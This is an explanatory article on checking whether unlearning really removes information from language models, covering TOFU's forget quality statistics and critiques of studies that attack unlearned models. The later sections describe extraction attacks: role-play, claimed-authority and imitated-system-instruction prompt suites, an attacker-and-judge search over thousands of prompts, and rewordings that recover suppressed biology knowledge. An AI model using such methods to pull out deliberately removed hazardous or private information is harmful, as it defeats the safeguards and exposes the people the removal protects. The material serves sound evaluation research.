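# Checking that unlearned information stays removed from an AI model

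## What an unlearning claim says and what could make it false

Machine unlearning is the practice of changing a trained AI model so that it no longer holds or uses chosen information, without retraining it from scratch. Most current work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which produce text by predicting one word fragment (a token) after another. A developer might want to unlearn a private person's details, the text of a novel, or knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. It is hard to check afterwards that the information is gone, partly because nobody can simply look it up in the model, and partly because people use "forgotten" to mean quite different things.

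### Where a model keeps what it learned

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers called parameters or weights. During training, software feeds the model a passage, compares its prediction of each next token with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the weights to make the actual token slightly more probable next time. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Each passage leaves only many small changes to weights that other passages have also changed. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes facts in a model as entangled, so that changing the weights behind one fact can disturb unrelated ones.

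A model can hold only a limited amount of text word for word. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random strings, which contain no pattern to learn, so the models could predict them only by storing them. GPT-type models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. If that figure carries over to a model with eight billion parameters (their largest had 1.5 billion), the model can hold around 3.6 gigabytes, too little to store most of its roughly 7 terabytes of training text verbatim. The text it does store verbatim is an uneven sample. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, found that models reproduce more of their training text the larger they are, the more often the text recurs in the training data, and the more of it the prompt quotes.

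Deleting the source file therefore changes the dataset but not the weights. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a face recognition service, where erasing a user's stored photographs does not remove their influence on the recogniser. A developer cannot delete that influence by hand, because model parameters have no equivalent of a database row that one could find and remove (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024, *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*).

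Developers can remove the file's influence by training a new model without it, but this discards all the earlier training, and thousands of people may each send a deletion request. Developers can reduce the retraining by training separate sub-models on separate slices of the data, so that a deletion requires retraining only one sub-model. They have to set this up before training begins, so for a large model that already exists, the remaining option is unlearning.

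People want unlearning for different reasons, which call for different evidence. Article 17 of the EU's data protection regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and researchers commonly read it as applying to trained models, although Bogen and colleagues note that this reading is still disputed. Copyright holders object to outputs that closely resemble their work. Safety researchers want to remove hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry or computer security. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, consider privacy the most promising of these uses, since a privacy request names particular data. A hazardous capability is harder to remove because a model may reassemble it from harmless knowledge that it keeps.

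### The main families of method

All the methods start from the original model, meaning the model before unlearning. The developer assembles a forget set of examples containing the information to remove, and usually a retain set of examples containing information to keep.

The most direct unlearning method, gradient ascent, reverses training. Ordinary training lowers the loss, a number that is high when the model assigns the true text a low probability, whereas gradient ascent raises the loss on the forget set. Because this alone tends to damage the model severely, developers usually combine it with ordinary training on the retain set. They minimise L(retain) − λL(forget), where L is the loss and λ sets the weight given to forgetting. The loss on the forget set has no upper limit, so training can keep raising it and never converge.

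Preference-style objectives limit this problem by adapting the training that teaches chatbots to favour one answer over another. They treat the forget-set answer as the disfavoured one. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) measures how far the model has moved from the original and bounds the penalty, which avoids the runaway. SimNPO refines NPO by adjusting for answer length.

A third family of methods changes the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes from the text and passes to the next layer. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) trains the model so that forget-set text produces representations close to a random vector, which gives later layers little usable information.

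The easiest option leaves the weights alone. A developer can put an instruction in the system prompt, the hidden text that precedes every user's message, telling the model not to discuss a subject. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) counts adjustments of inputs and outputs as "inference-time" unlearning. These adjustments are weaker than unlearning as defined at the start of this section, since anyone who removes the instruction has the original model back. Output filters have the same limitation and another, which Bogen and colleagues illustrate with Spiderman. A filter must be able to recognise Spiderman to block him, so the system as a whole still contains the information.

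None of these families is clearly best. *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) scored eleven methods on four criteria: forgetting, retained performance, whether an outsider could tell that something had been unlearned, and whether the provider could show evidence of the deletion. No method met all four, and only one passed on retained performance.

### Three things "forgotten" can mean

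For *TOFU*, a widely used benchmark, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. Researchers train a model further on these biographies (fine-tuning) and then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. One of the invented authors, used as an example in *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (2025), is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, born in Kuwait City in 1956. Suppose he is among the authors to be forgotten (the forget set), and the developer reports that the model has forgotten where he was born.

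An unlearning claim may mean only that the model fails a given test, for example that it did not answer "Kuwait City" when asked the benchmark's question. A refusal or gibberish would count as success on this reading.

An unlearning claim may also mean that the model behaves like a reference model, one trained in the same way but without the forget set. This is a stricter standard. A model that was never trained on Al-Kuwaiti would probably answer with a plausible city, so a model that produces gibberish when his name comes up does not resemble it. TOFU can supply a reference model because fine-tuning takes relatively little compute. Maini and colleagues fine-tune a second copy on the retain set alone and compare it statistically with the unlearned model to get the benchmark's forget quality score. This comparison is mostly impractical for a large commercial model because, according to Qiu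 and colleagues, retraining costs too much and outside auditors cannot access the training data.

Closeness to a reference model can mean similar weights or similar behaviour. Exact unlearning, the strictest version, requires the procedure to produce models with the same probability distribution as retraining would. The standard is a distribution because training involves chance, so even two retrained models differ. Approximate unlearning only requires the result to be near that standard, either in the weights or in the responses to relevant questions. Some approximate methods come with a certificate, a mathematical bound on the distance from that standard under stated assumptions, but most methods for language models do not.

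Or the report may mean that nobody can recover the birthplace by any method in a stated family. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, base their argument on the gap between this reading and the weaker ones. They define behavioural forgetting as a model appearing to forget under one specified set of test conditions. Information inaccessibility means that the information can't be recovered through a specified family of access mechanisms, which they call access paths. An access path can be a rewording, a translation, an encoded query, a hostile extraction procedure, or anything else through which the same information might come out. Retraining the model on a little related material also counts.

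To fix the failings of the eleven methods, Tiwary and colleagues propose a remedy that includes a sampler. It drafts each reply with the *original* model, checks the draft against the unlearned one, and rejects drafts that seem to contain forgotten content. By their measurements, forgetting then converges to that of a retrained model. But the deployed system still contains the whole original model, so someone who obtains the weights gets all of the information, even if someone who can only send questions may get none of it. Whether the information is "gone" therefore depends on which of these people the claim is about.

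Lizzo and Heck propose testing at three increasingly severe levels: the original benchmark questions, versions that change the form but keep the meaning, and deliberate attempts at recovery, including relearning. They concede that no amount of such testing certifies deletion. Broader testing takes more resources, so a critic could defend a fixed benchmark as a reasonable practical standard. Lizzo and Heck accept this for the narrow claim that the model passed that benchmark, but deny that it supports any claim about privacy. That seems right, and the narrow claim can be enough. Shankar and colleagues match threats to the depth of forgetting each requires. They judge that stopping the output suffices for copyrighted text, but that hazardous knowledge calls for a model equivalent to one that never saw the material, a standard no method they reviewed meets.

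### Removing a document and removing what it said

Even after a document is perfectly removed, a model can still reproduce text from it. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch and collected 50-token sequences that a model could finish word for word when given the first 25 tokens. They then removed every exact copy of those sequences from the training data and trained a new model on the rest. The new model still completed about 40 per cent of the sequences.

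The deletion had worked as intended, but near-duplicates and shorter fragments of the text had survived the filter. Some sequences were also simple patterns, such as counting, that a model can continue without having seen them. A stricter filter that also caught partial matches brought the figure down to about 1 per cent, so thorough cleaning is mostly enough for verbatim text. Facts and skills are harder to remove, because a document can contain the same fact without sharing a phrase with the removed document.

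A model can sometimes reveal a private fact that no remaining document states. Bogen and colleagues imagine a developer who retrains a model without one person's records. A user then gives the model that person's address and demographic details, and the model correctly infers a health condition from what it learned about similar people.

An unlearning claim therefore has to specify which data the reference model was trained without. If only certain data points were left out, the reference model may still have learned the same information from other data, and an unlearned model can match it perfectly and still answer questions about that information. This may satisfy a deletion request, but it would be useless for hazardous knowledge, where the relevant reference is a model that saw none of the documents carrying the knowledge. Deciding which documents those are takes a good deal of judgement.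 Bogen and colleagues ask, for example, whether removing Spiderman should include removing photographs of people in Spiderman costumes at Halloween. TOFU avoids this difficulty by using fictional authors, so that the fine-tuning data is the only source of facts about them. This makes for clean experiments, but success on TOFU is weak evidence that a method can remove facts that appear all over the web.

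### Questions change, and so do models

The conditions under which a model is tested for forgetting differ from those under which it is later used. Researchers call this difference distribution shift, and it takes two forms in unlearning.

An unlearning claim can prove false when the questions change. Maini and colleagues already worried that unlearning might alter a model's outputs only near particular queries. *Position* (2024), a critique of unlearning benchmarks, gives a simple demonstration that puts two TOFU questions in a single message, one about a forgotten author and one about a retained author. A model retrained without the forget set answered both. A model that had unlearned by a preference-style method refused the entire message, including the question about the retained author. Another method uses a classifier to detect forget-set questions. The classifier labelled the combined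 message harmless, and the model answered both questions correctly, including the one about the forgotten author. Neither failure required an attack, since people often ask two questions at once.

In the other form, the model changes while the questions stay the same. A customer fine-tunes it on company documents, an engineer compresses it to run on cheaper hardware, or the developer continues training and releases a later checkpoint (a saved version of the weights). A test result applies only to the weights tested. If those weights held the information in suppressed form, a change made for unrelated reasons might bring it back. How much this matters depends on who can change the model. If the weights are openly published, anyone can change them without the developer knowing.

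### The strongest claim, and a lucky guess

These distinctions fit into one line of shorthand. Let U be the unlearned model and N a reference model that never had the information. Let P be the stated family of access paths, and let R(p, M) be the recovery score, the rate at which path p gets the right answer out of model M. With a tolerance t, the strongest claim is that

R(p, U) − R(p, N) ≤ t, for every path p in P.

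Each path has to come with its full procedure, including the number of attempts it allows. If a path alters the model, for example by fine-tuning it, the tester has to alter N in the same way. Otherwise, the comparison would count information added by the fine-tuning as information the unlearned model had retained.

Subtracting the reference model's score corrects for answers a model can guess without having learned them. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 generate each author's name from the place of birth, the gender and the year of birth, so a model with no training data about Al-Kuwaiti can still guess from his name that he was born in Kuwait City.

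In an invented example, a tester asks each model for the birthplace 2,000 times. The original model names Kuwait City in 95 per cent of its replies, the unlearned model in 40 per cent and the reference model, which is guessing, in 38 per cent. The unlearned model exceeds the guessing rate by 2 points, so with a tolerance of 5 points the claim survives this path, although 40 per cent on its own would look like a failure to forget. (With only 100 replies from each model, chance alone would typically shift the difference by about 7 points, so the test would be inconclusive.) When the tester tries a different wording, the unlearned model gives the right city 70 per cent of the time and the reference model 41 per cent. That excess of 29 points makes the claim false, however many other paths it passed, because it covered every path in the family. The claim would have stood if the family had excluded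 that wording, which is a reason to read the list of paths before the result.

The subtraction also accounts for prompts that largely supply the answer. Morris and colleagues observe that people can coerce a language model into producing almost any string, so producing one does not prove that the model memorised it. A prompt that practically contains the answer will elicit it from both models, so the difference stays small.

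The inequality sets only an upper limit on how often the unlearned model gives the removed answer. If the model never says Kuwait City, where a model without the information would guess it 38 per cent of the time, the claim holds, but the avoidance is conspicuous. Tiwary and colleagues point out that evidence of a successful deletion is also evidence that the data was once there and that someone asked for its removal. A person who wants no trace left also needs the two-sided standard, under which the unlearned model guesses the answer about as often as a model never trained on data about him.

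## A standard forgetting test, then the same facts asked by hostile prompts

TOFU's forget quality score applies this two-sided standard. It measures how much more likely the unlearned model is to give correct answers than wrong ones, and compares that with the reference model. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, took models that mostly scored well on it and asked them for the same facts with hostile prompts. They reported that most of the facts came back. Hostile prompts probably do bring facts back, but the reported leak rates are hard to rely on, partly because of how the team counted leaks and partly because of a comparison they did not make.

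### From truth ratios to forget quality

TOFU's three standard forget sets contain 40, 200 or 400 questions (1, 5 or 10 per cent of the data).

For each question q, the tester takes a paraphrase of the correct answer, written ã, and five wrong answers in the same sentence form. One question asks which genre an invented author called Carmen Montenegro writes in. The paraphrase says historical fiction, and one of the wrong answers says romance. Maini and colleagues define the truth ratio as

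R = [average over the five wrong answers â of P(â | q)^(1/|â|)] ÷ P(ã | q)^(1/|ã|),

where P(a | q) is the probability that the model assigns to answer a after reading the question, and |a| is the number of tokens in the answer. Every extra token lowers the probability of the whole text, so the exponent converts it to a per-token average, which makes long and short answers comparable. The formula uses a paraphrase because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact training sentence. A model could lose that sentence and still favour the fact.

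If a model gives the true paraphrase an average probability of 0.5 per token and the wrong answers 0.1, the truth ratio is 0.2, which means the model rates the truth as clearly more likely. A model that never learned Montenegro's genre should assign the options about equal probability, which puts the ratio near 1.

A single ratio says little, since a reference model will also favour some correct answers by luck. The tester therefore computes the ratio for every forget-set question on both models and compares the two collections with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. For any value x, let F_U(x) be the share of the unlearned model's ratios that are at or below x, and F_R(x) the same share for the reference model. The test finds the x at which these shares differ most:

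D = max over x of |F_U(x) − F_R(x)|.

If half of one model's ratios lie below some value and only 30 per cent of the other model's do, D is at least 0.2. The test converts D into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. This p-value is the forget quality, and a value near 1 counts as good forgetting.

### Why a high p-value is weak evidence

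A low p-value is evidence that the two models differ. A high one means only that the test found no difference, and a small test can miss a large one. With n answers from one model and m from the other, the test declares a difference at significance level α when

D > c(α) × √((n + m) / nm), where c(α) = √(−½ ln(α/2)).

At the 0.1 significance level, c is about 1.22. The critical distance is then about 0.27 with 40 answers per model and about 0.09 with 400, so a gap of 0.2 passes on the smallest forget set and fails on the largest. The p-value for that gap is roughly 0.4 with 40 answers and 0.0000002 with 400.

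Maini and colleagues' own checks show the same effect. They compared the reference model with a Llama-2-7B that had learned all the authors and unlearned none. The p-value was 0.0005 on the smallest forget set and about 10⁻¹⁹ on the largest. They also tested a Llama-2-7B that had never seen any TOFU data. Its p-value was 0.165 on the smallest set but only 0.003 on the largest. It probably failed on the largest set because the reference model had learned the style of TOFU answers from the authors it kept. So a low p-value does not prove that a model still holds the facts it was meant to forget either.

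This affects how to read some of Gupta and colleagues' results. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on all of TOFU and applied six unlearning methods to it. Two of these leave the weights unchanged. ICUL adds worked examples with wrong answers to the prompt, and SPUL adds a few learned vectors. ICUL's forget quality was 0.405 on the smallest set, 0.088 on the middle one and 0.006 on the largest. Gupta and colleagues describe this as a collapse as the forget set grows, but converting the p-values back to distances gives gaps of about 0.20, 0.125 and 0.12. SPUL's gaps also shrink while its score falls from 0.266 to about 0.001. The scores fell because the larger test was better at detecting a difference. Gaps measured on 40 answers are noisy, so the shrinkage may be chance, but these scores are no evidence that either method got worse.

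The other four methods change the weights: NPO, SimNPO, RMU and AltPO (which trains the model towards a plausible alternative answer). NPO, SimNPO and AltPO scored between 0.919 and 0.999 on all three sets. Their scores on 400 questions imply gaps below 0.04, which is much better evidence of resemblance than the same scores on 40 questions. But the attacks used the models that had unlearned only 40 questions, because attacking takes a lot of computation.

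Forget quality has other weaknesses that a larger sample does not fix. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) compares scores based on the original answers with scores based on the paraphrases, and finds that forget quality depends heavily on which the tester uses. Maini and colleagues warn that a model producing gibberish may pass, because it can assign equally low probabilities to right and wrong answers. A model with random weights failed in their own checks, so it is unclear how often this happens. They pair forget quality with a measure of general usefulness to catch such models. Even with this added measure, the test only uses plainly worded questions.

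### The same 40 facts under attack

The 40 questions concern two authors, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti and Nikolai Abilov. Gupta and colleagues adapted an attack procedure that Rybak, Batorski and colleagues (2026) introduced in *REBEL*. One language model, the attacker, writes a prompt intended to draw out the answer, and the unlearned model replies. Another language model, the judge, compares the reply with the correct answer and scores its leakage from 0 to 1. Any reply scoring above 0.2 counts as a leak. If the attack fails, the attacker rewrites the prompt and tries again.

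The prompts came in eight suites. Some assigned the model a role, claimed an authority or purpose that entitled the user to an answer, or imitated system-level instructions. Others asked the question directly, as a hypothetical, as multiple choice or as a structured reasoning task. One suite gave the model a text to complete. The 40 questions, eight suites and four methods produced 1,280 scored replies. The table shows the percentage that counted as leaks.

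| Prompt suite | NPO | SimNPO | AltPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 75.0 | 80.0 | 77.5 | 87.5 |
| Claimed authority | 82.5 | 82.5 | 90.0 | 87.5 |
| Imitated system instructions | 87.5 | 85.0 | 90.0 | 87.5 |
| Text completion | 72.5 | 77.5 | 75.0 | 95.0 |
| Direct | 77.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 82.5 |
| Hypothetical | 80.0 | 77.5 | 85.0 | 82.5 |
| Multiple choice | 47.5 | 50.0 | 45.0 | 70.0 |
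| Structured reasoning | 60.0 | 65.0 | 60.0 | 82.5 |
| **Average** | **72.8** | **74.7** | **75.3** | **84.3** |
| Forget quality, same models | 0.919 | 0.999 | 0.919 | 0.765 |

For comparison, Gupta and colleagues' "unprotected base model" leaked 87.5 per cent. They do not define the term, but presumably mean the model fine-tuned on TOFU before any unlearning. If so, unlearning lowered the leak rate by only 3 to 15 percentage points. In a Microsoft Research post of 30 November 2026, *Forgotten, or just hidden?*, the team describes this as a gap between information that looks forgotten and information that resists recovery.

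Oddly, the direct suite had a leak rate of 77.5 to 82.5 per cent, about as high as the more elaborate attacks, even though its prompts barely alter the original question. Either these models reveal the facts when asked almost directly, or the judge counts something other than the facts as a leak. Gupta and colleagues do not report a leak rate for the unaltered English questions, which would help show which explanation is right. Plain translations of the questions into seven other languages had a leak rate of only 2.95 per cent, but those leaks were measured differently.

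RMU's 95 per cent on text completion is also strange, since a model that had unlearned nothing averaged 87.5 per cent across suites, and unlearning should not make facts easier to extract. Comparing one result with an average is inexact, but the difference is a reason to look closely at the judge.

### What the judge counted as a leak

Researchers use language models as judges because simpler measures miss reworded answers. The usual simpler measure is ROUGE-L, which scores how much of the reference answer's wording appears in the reply in the same order. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) describes "spurious unlearning", in which the metrics indicate success but the replies only rephrase the sensitive information, and argues that model-based judging is closer to human opinion.

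Gupta and colleagues checked their judge against ROUGE-L and found a correlation of 0.924 across the 1,280 replies, which they take as support for the judge. The correlation is also a concern because it suggests that the judge was largely measuring overlap in wording, and a TOFU answer takes much of its wording from the question. For example, when given an attack prompt about what Al-Kuwaiti's parents did for a living, the model unlearned with SimNPO replied that they were an architect and a journalist. The correct answer is a florist and a game developer. The false reply shares 11 of the correct answer's 14 words, and the judge scored it 0.739, well above the threshold.

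One of the researchers audited that reply and nine others by hand, without seeing the judge's scores or which method had produced each reply. The automated decision agreed with the researcher in seven of the ten cases. It counted two false replies as leaks and missed one real leak. The missed reply correctly identified Abilov as LGBTQ+ and scored 0.190, just under the threshold. Another reply, which wrongly credited Abilov with a series of programming manuals, scored 0.189.

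Moving the threshold would not help much, because no threshold classifies more than eight of the ten replies correctly. NPO reproduced a 27-word answer about Abilov's parents word for word, but the judge gave it 0.629, less than it gave the invented architect and journalist. Gupta and colleagues chose the ten replies to cover all the methods and suites, and rightly say that the result does not estimate the judge's accuracy. Even with a random sample of ten, the true agreement could be anywhere from about 35 to 93 per cent.

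Three of the audited replies came from RMU, the method with the highest leak rate, and none was a clear leak. Two described Abilov as an author of programming books. The third, which the auditor labelled a partial leak, described his LGBTQ+ identity as leading him to explore identity and inclusion in his writing. But the question was how his LGBTQ+ identity influenced his work, so a model with no information about him could have generated the same answer. On this evidence, RMU's 84.3 per cent leak rate may consist largely of confidently invented answers.

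The audit's results are much worse for NPO and AltPO. AltPO named Al-Kuwaiti's literary prize, the Prix Goncourt, in the exact words of the TOFU answer, and reproduced a whole sentence about the themes of Abilov's work. A model cannot guess a 27-word sentence exactly. Both models had clearly kept information from the forget set, despite forget quality scores of 0.919.

### What a model that never knew would have said

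Gupta and colleagues don't report attacking a reference model. They needed a reference model to calculate forget quality, so they could have sent it the same prompts and counted its leaks with the same judge. Without that count, readers can't tell how many of the leaks come from retained facts rather than lucky guesses or similar wording.

In the paper's main illustration, a model unlearned with SimNPO has a near-perfect forget quality of 0.999 but still answers "Kuwait City" when asked where Al-Kuwaiti was born. A model could guess that from his name. In another audited case, the leaked fact is that he is male.

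Maini and colleagues measured how closely a model's wording matches the correct answers when it hasn't learned the facts. Before any training on TOFU, Llama-2-7B scored an average ROUGE of 0.36 on its questions, and a smaller model, Phi-1.5, scored 0.44. After training, they scored 0.98 and 0.87. A reference model trained on the other authors would probably score higher than the untrained models, since it has learned how TOFU answers are phrased. Gupta's judge used its own scale, so its threshold of 0.2 isn't the same as a ROUGE of 0.2. But the two measures were so closely correlated that a model that hasn't learned the facts might well cross the threshold often.

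The conclusion could depend heavily on how much a reference model leaks under these attacks. Suppose it leaked 60 per cent (an invented figure). The original model would then leak 27.5 points more than the reference model, and the NPO model 12.8 points more, so NPO would have removed about half of the excess. If the reference model leaked only 20 per cent, NPO would have left nearly four fifths of the excess in place.

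Some evidence suggests that guessing isn't the whole explanation. Easy guesses should be easy for every model, so the same questions should score high whichever unlearning method the researchers used. But the leakage scores for different methods were only weakly correlated, with correlations from −0.02 to 0.29. This is weak evidence, because the correlations depend on how high the scores were, while the leak rates depend only on how many scores passed 0.2. A noisy judge would also weaken the correlations.

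The sample is also small, because the 320 prompts used to test each method cover only 40 facts about two people, each asked in eight ways. With 40 questions per suite, chance alone moves a suite's leak rate by about 6 points, so the averages for NPO, SimNPO and AltPO are effectively tied. Gupta and colleagues tested one three-billion-parameter model and say that larger models and other families may behave differently.

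### Searching for a prompt that works

The original REBEL experiments used more questions and a stricter judge. Rybak and colleagues attacked models of one billion parameters that had unlearned TOFU's 400-question set by seven different methods. For each question, the attacker first writes 1,500 variants. The judge scores the replies, and the attacker then writes 80 further variants of each of the 20 best prompts. The search continues for up to five rounds and 4,220 prompts, but it stops as soon as one prompt succeeds, and the question then counts as leaked.

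The judge had instructions to accept only the exact answer or a very close paraphrase, and to record no leak when in doubt. Leak rates for plain questions were between 0 and 4.75 per cent. After the search, they ranged from 8.25 per cent for gradient difference (gradient ascent combined with training on the retain set) to 60 per cent for SimNPO. RMU's rate rose from 0.25 to 16.5 per cent.

The low leak rates on plain questions show that this judge rarely mistook an ordinary reply for a leak, but even rare mistakes can matter over thousands of attempts. If a judge wrongly accepted one reply in 10,000, a search of 4,220 independent replies would produce a false leak on about a third of the questions. Rybak and colleagues also drew 1,000 replies per question without adapting the prompt, and the leak rate was only 1.75 per cent for both RMU and gradient difference. Even if all of those leaks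 were judging mistakes, the longer search would produce false leaks on perhaps 7 per cent of questions. Mistakes are therefore unlikely to explain all of RMU's 16.5 per cent in that search, though they could explain most of the 8.25 per cent for gradient difference.

A more serious difficulty is that REBEL's attacker knows the correct answer. It is instructed not to reveal it, but does so in a published example. One of the invented authors, Hina Ameen, grew up in Karachi, and the expected answer links the city's landscape to her understanding of geology. The SimNPO model named Karachi in reply to the plain question, but the judge wrongly scored this 0.20, as a failure to extract the answer. The attacker then wrote prompts that mentioned both Karachi and geology. The model elaborated on them, and the judge recorded a leak at 0.95. The model had already leaked the city in its first reply, but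 the reply recorded as a success consists largely of material from the prompt. In another example, the attack is counted as recovering the South Asian setting of novels by an author called Rajeev Majumdar, which is a natural guess from his name.

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that some evaluations put so much new information into the model that they may re-teach the knowledge they appear to recover. They propose that a test should add as little information as possible. REBEL would come closer to that standard if the attacker could not see the answer, though the search would then need another way to identify which prompts were improving. Running the same search against a reference model would be easier and would show how many successes come from hints and guesses, but Rybak and colleagues do not report doing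 this.

The judge also failed on a question whose correct answer was that no public information existed about an author's next book. The unlearned model invented a title, and the judge counted it as a leak. The search could not succeed on this question because the correct answer looked just like a refusal.

REBEL's other test used 100 biology questions from WMDP, a benchmark of four-option questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. The six unlearned models scored between 21 and 32 per cent on the plain questions, where guessing would give 25 per cent, and between 31 and 93 per cent after the search for hostile prompts. In this test, the attacker could see the correct option and the probability the model gave each option. In one published example, the rewritten question contains an absolute qualifier that changes its meaning, so the model's switch to the "correct" letter is poor evidence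 that it knew the original answer.

Even so, the differences between methods are hard to explain by steering alone. The model that reached 93 per cent had learned to reply "I don't know" to forget-set questions. On TOFU, the same method almost eliminated the correct wording from the replies, yet the model still assigned the true answers an average probability of 0.55. This training teaches a model to refuse but does little to the underlying information.

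The ranking of methods by their success against one attack is also unstable. SimNPO leaked more than NPO on TOFU (60 per cent compared with 36.25) but less on WMDP (33 compared with 60). In Gupta and colleagues' study, the two leaked almost equally.

### Rewordings that cannot contain the answer

Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, applied each of a fixed list of rewordings, such as turning the question into a conversation or a poem, to all the WMDP biology questions. This avoided the problem of the informed attacker, because a change made to every question alike is unlikely to supply the answers. They tested eight unlearning methods on models from three families (Zephyr, Mistral and Llama 3). The questions were multiple choice, so they could score the replies without a judge.

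The original Zephyr model answered 66.5 per cent of the questions correctly. After unlearning with RMU or with a method called ELM (Erasure of Language Memory), its score fell to about 30 per cent. One of the rewordings then raised the ELM model's score to 57.3 per cent, recovering about three quarters of the loss. Jang and colleagues had no reference model, but the models unlearned with other methods serve as a rough control. The same rewording produced no comparable gain in those models, so it did not simply make the questions easier. This is strong evidence that ELM had suppressed the knowledge without removing it.

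Jang and colleagues also found a scoring error that can look like recovery. Only 40 per cent of the RMU model's replies consisted of a valid letter, and they scored the rest at 25 per cent, as guesses. Among the valid replies, accuracy was about 40 per cent. A prompt that made such a model reply with a letter more often could therefore raise its score without recovering any knowledge. To check for this, they recorded which of the four letters the model gave the highest probability, regardless of what it wrote. The two measures agreed closely. The researchers conclude that formatting explains many of the recoveries that earlier studies reported.

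Four of the methods that resisted rewording, including gradient difference, also lowered the model's score on a short test of general knowledge, so some of their robustness may come from broad damage to the model. RMU and two others resisted rewording while leaving general ability roughly intact.

RMU was one of the more robust methods in Jang and colleagues' study and fairly robust in REBEL's TOFU test, but it leaked the most of the four methods that Gupta and colleagues attacked. The studies used different models and forget sets, so all three results could be correct. Given RMU's audited replies, though, the most likely explanation for Gupta and colleagues' result is that the judge wrongly counted fluent fabrications about Abilov as facts the model had retained. Sending the same prompts to a model trained only on the retain set would test this, since that model should fabricate just as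 much.

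## The same facts in other languages, under other names and in derived text

Hostile prompts show what a determined person can get out of an unlearned model, but ordinary users also stray from the benchmark's wording. They ask in Spanish, call a person by another name, or ask about something that follows from the removed fact. The further a question is from the forget set, the less clear it is whether a correct answer breaks the developer's promise.

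### Seven versions of one benchmark

In *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) translated TOFU into Spanish, Italian, Hindi and Chinese. They also wrote the Hindi and Chinese versions in Latin letters to separate the effect of language from that of script. The resulting benchmark, cTOFU, has seven versions of the same invented biographies, including the English original.

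A bad translation could make a model look as if it had forgotten something, so fluent bilingual reviewers checked 400 random examples of each translated version. In their later paper on behavioural forgetting, Lizzo and Heck report that the share of examples that kept the author's identity and the facts intact ranged from 93.25 per cent for romanised Chinese to 99.25 per cent for Italian. For Hindi in Devanagari script, it was 96.5 per cent.

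The experiments use the 400-question forget set. The researchers unlearn it in one language, compute forget quality in another, and count a score above 0.1 as a pass. (The first paper describes forget quality as a comparison with the original model. This must be a slip, because the original model would then match itself perfectly, and its scores are around 10⁻¹⁵.)

The table gives results for the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 with an unlearning method called UNLEARN. The figures in brackets are approximate gaps between the model's truth ratios and the reference model's, calculated from the p-values. With 400 answers per model, a gap below about 0.087 passes.

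| Language of the test | Original model | After unlearning in English | After unlearning in Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ (0.29) | 0.257 (0.07) pass | 0.002 (0.13) fail |
| Spanish | 4 × 10⁻¹³ (0.27) | 0.197 (0.08) pass | 0.00004 (0.16) fail |
| Italian | 9 × 10⁻¹⁷ (0.31) | 0.249 (0.07) pass | 0.0000009 (0.19) fail |
| Hindi, Devanagari | 8 × 10⁻¹⁷ (0.31) | 0.040 (0.10) fail | 0.154 (0.08) pass |
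| Hindi, romanised | 8 × 10⁻¹² (0.26) | 0.174 (0.08) pass | 0.090 (0.09) fail |

After unlearning in English, the model failed only in Devanagari Hindi, and only narrowly. The gap there fell from 0.31 to 0.10, so most of the forgetting carried over. Hindi and English still differ by about 0.03, which is small enough that the few faulty translations might explain some of it.

Unlearning in Hindi gives much stronger evidence that forgetting can depend on the language. After it, about half of the original gap remained in English, and about three fifths in Spanish and Italian. A developer who tested this model only in Hindi would have concluded that the unlearning had worked. Lizzo and Heck think forgetting transfers better from English because the models saw more English in training.

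Aya 23, which was built to be multilingual, showed the same pattern. After unlearning in English, it passed in every version except Devanagari Hindi and Chinese characters. After unlearning in Hindi, it passed only in the two Hindi versions. Mixtral failed badly in Chinese, but its score for general usefulness in Chinese was only 0.05 before any unlearning, so this result means little. With Llama 2, an English-only model, unlearning in Spanish failed even when the test was in Spanish.

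Some of the apparent transfer between languages may be damage to the model, which may improve its forget quality score without any targeted forgetting. Unlearning in English lowered Llama 3's usefulness by 3 per cent in English but by 31 per cent in Hindi, and unlearning in Hindi lowered it by 31 per cent in English.

Lizzo and Heck also tried six other methods on the three multilingual models, and none passed even in English. UNLEARN is their own method, so it matters whether they tested the others fairly. NPO scored 0.029 on Llama 3 in their experiment, but Gupta and colleagues got 0.942 from NPO on the same 400 English questions with a smaller Llama model, so different settings might have helped.

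FLAT, a method that needs only the forget set, just missed the threshold in English with 0.084, which corresponds to a fall in the gap from 0.29 to 0.09. In Spanish the gap barely moved, from 0.27 to 0.26. Someone testing only in English would have found nearly complete forgetting and missed that there was almost none in Spanish.

### Shared and language-specific parts of the weights

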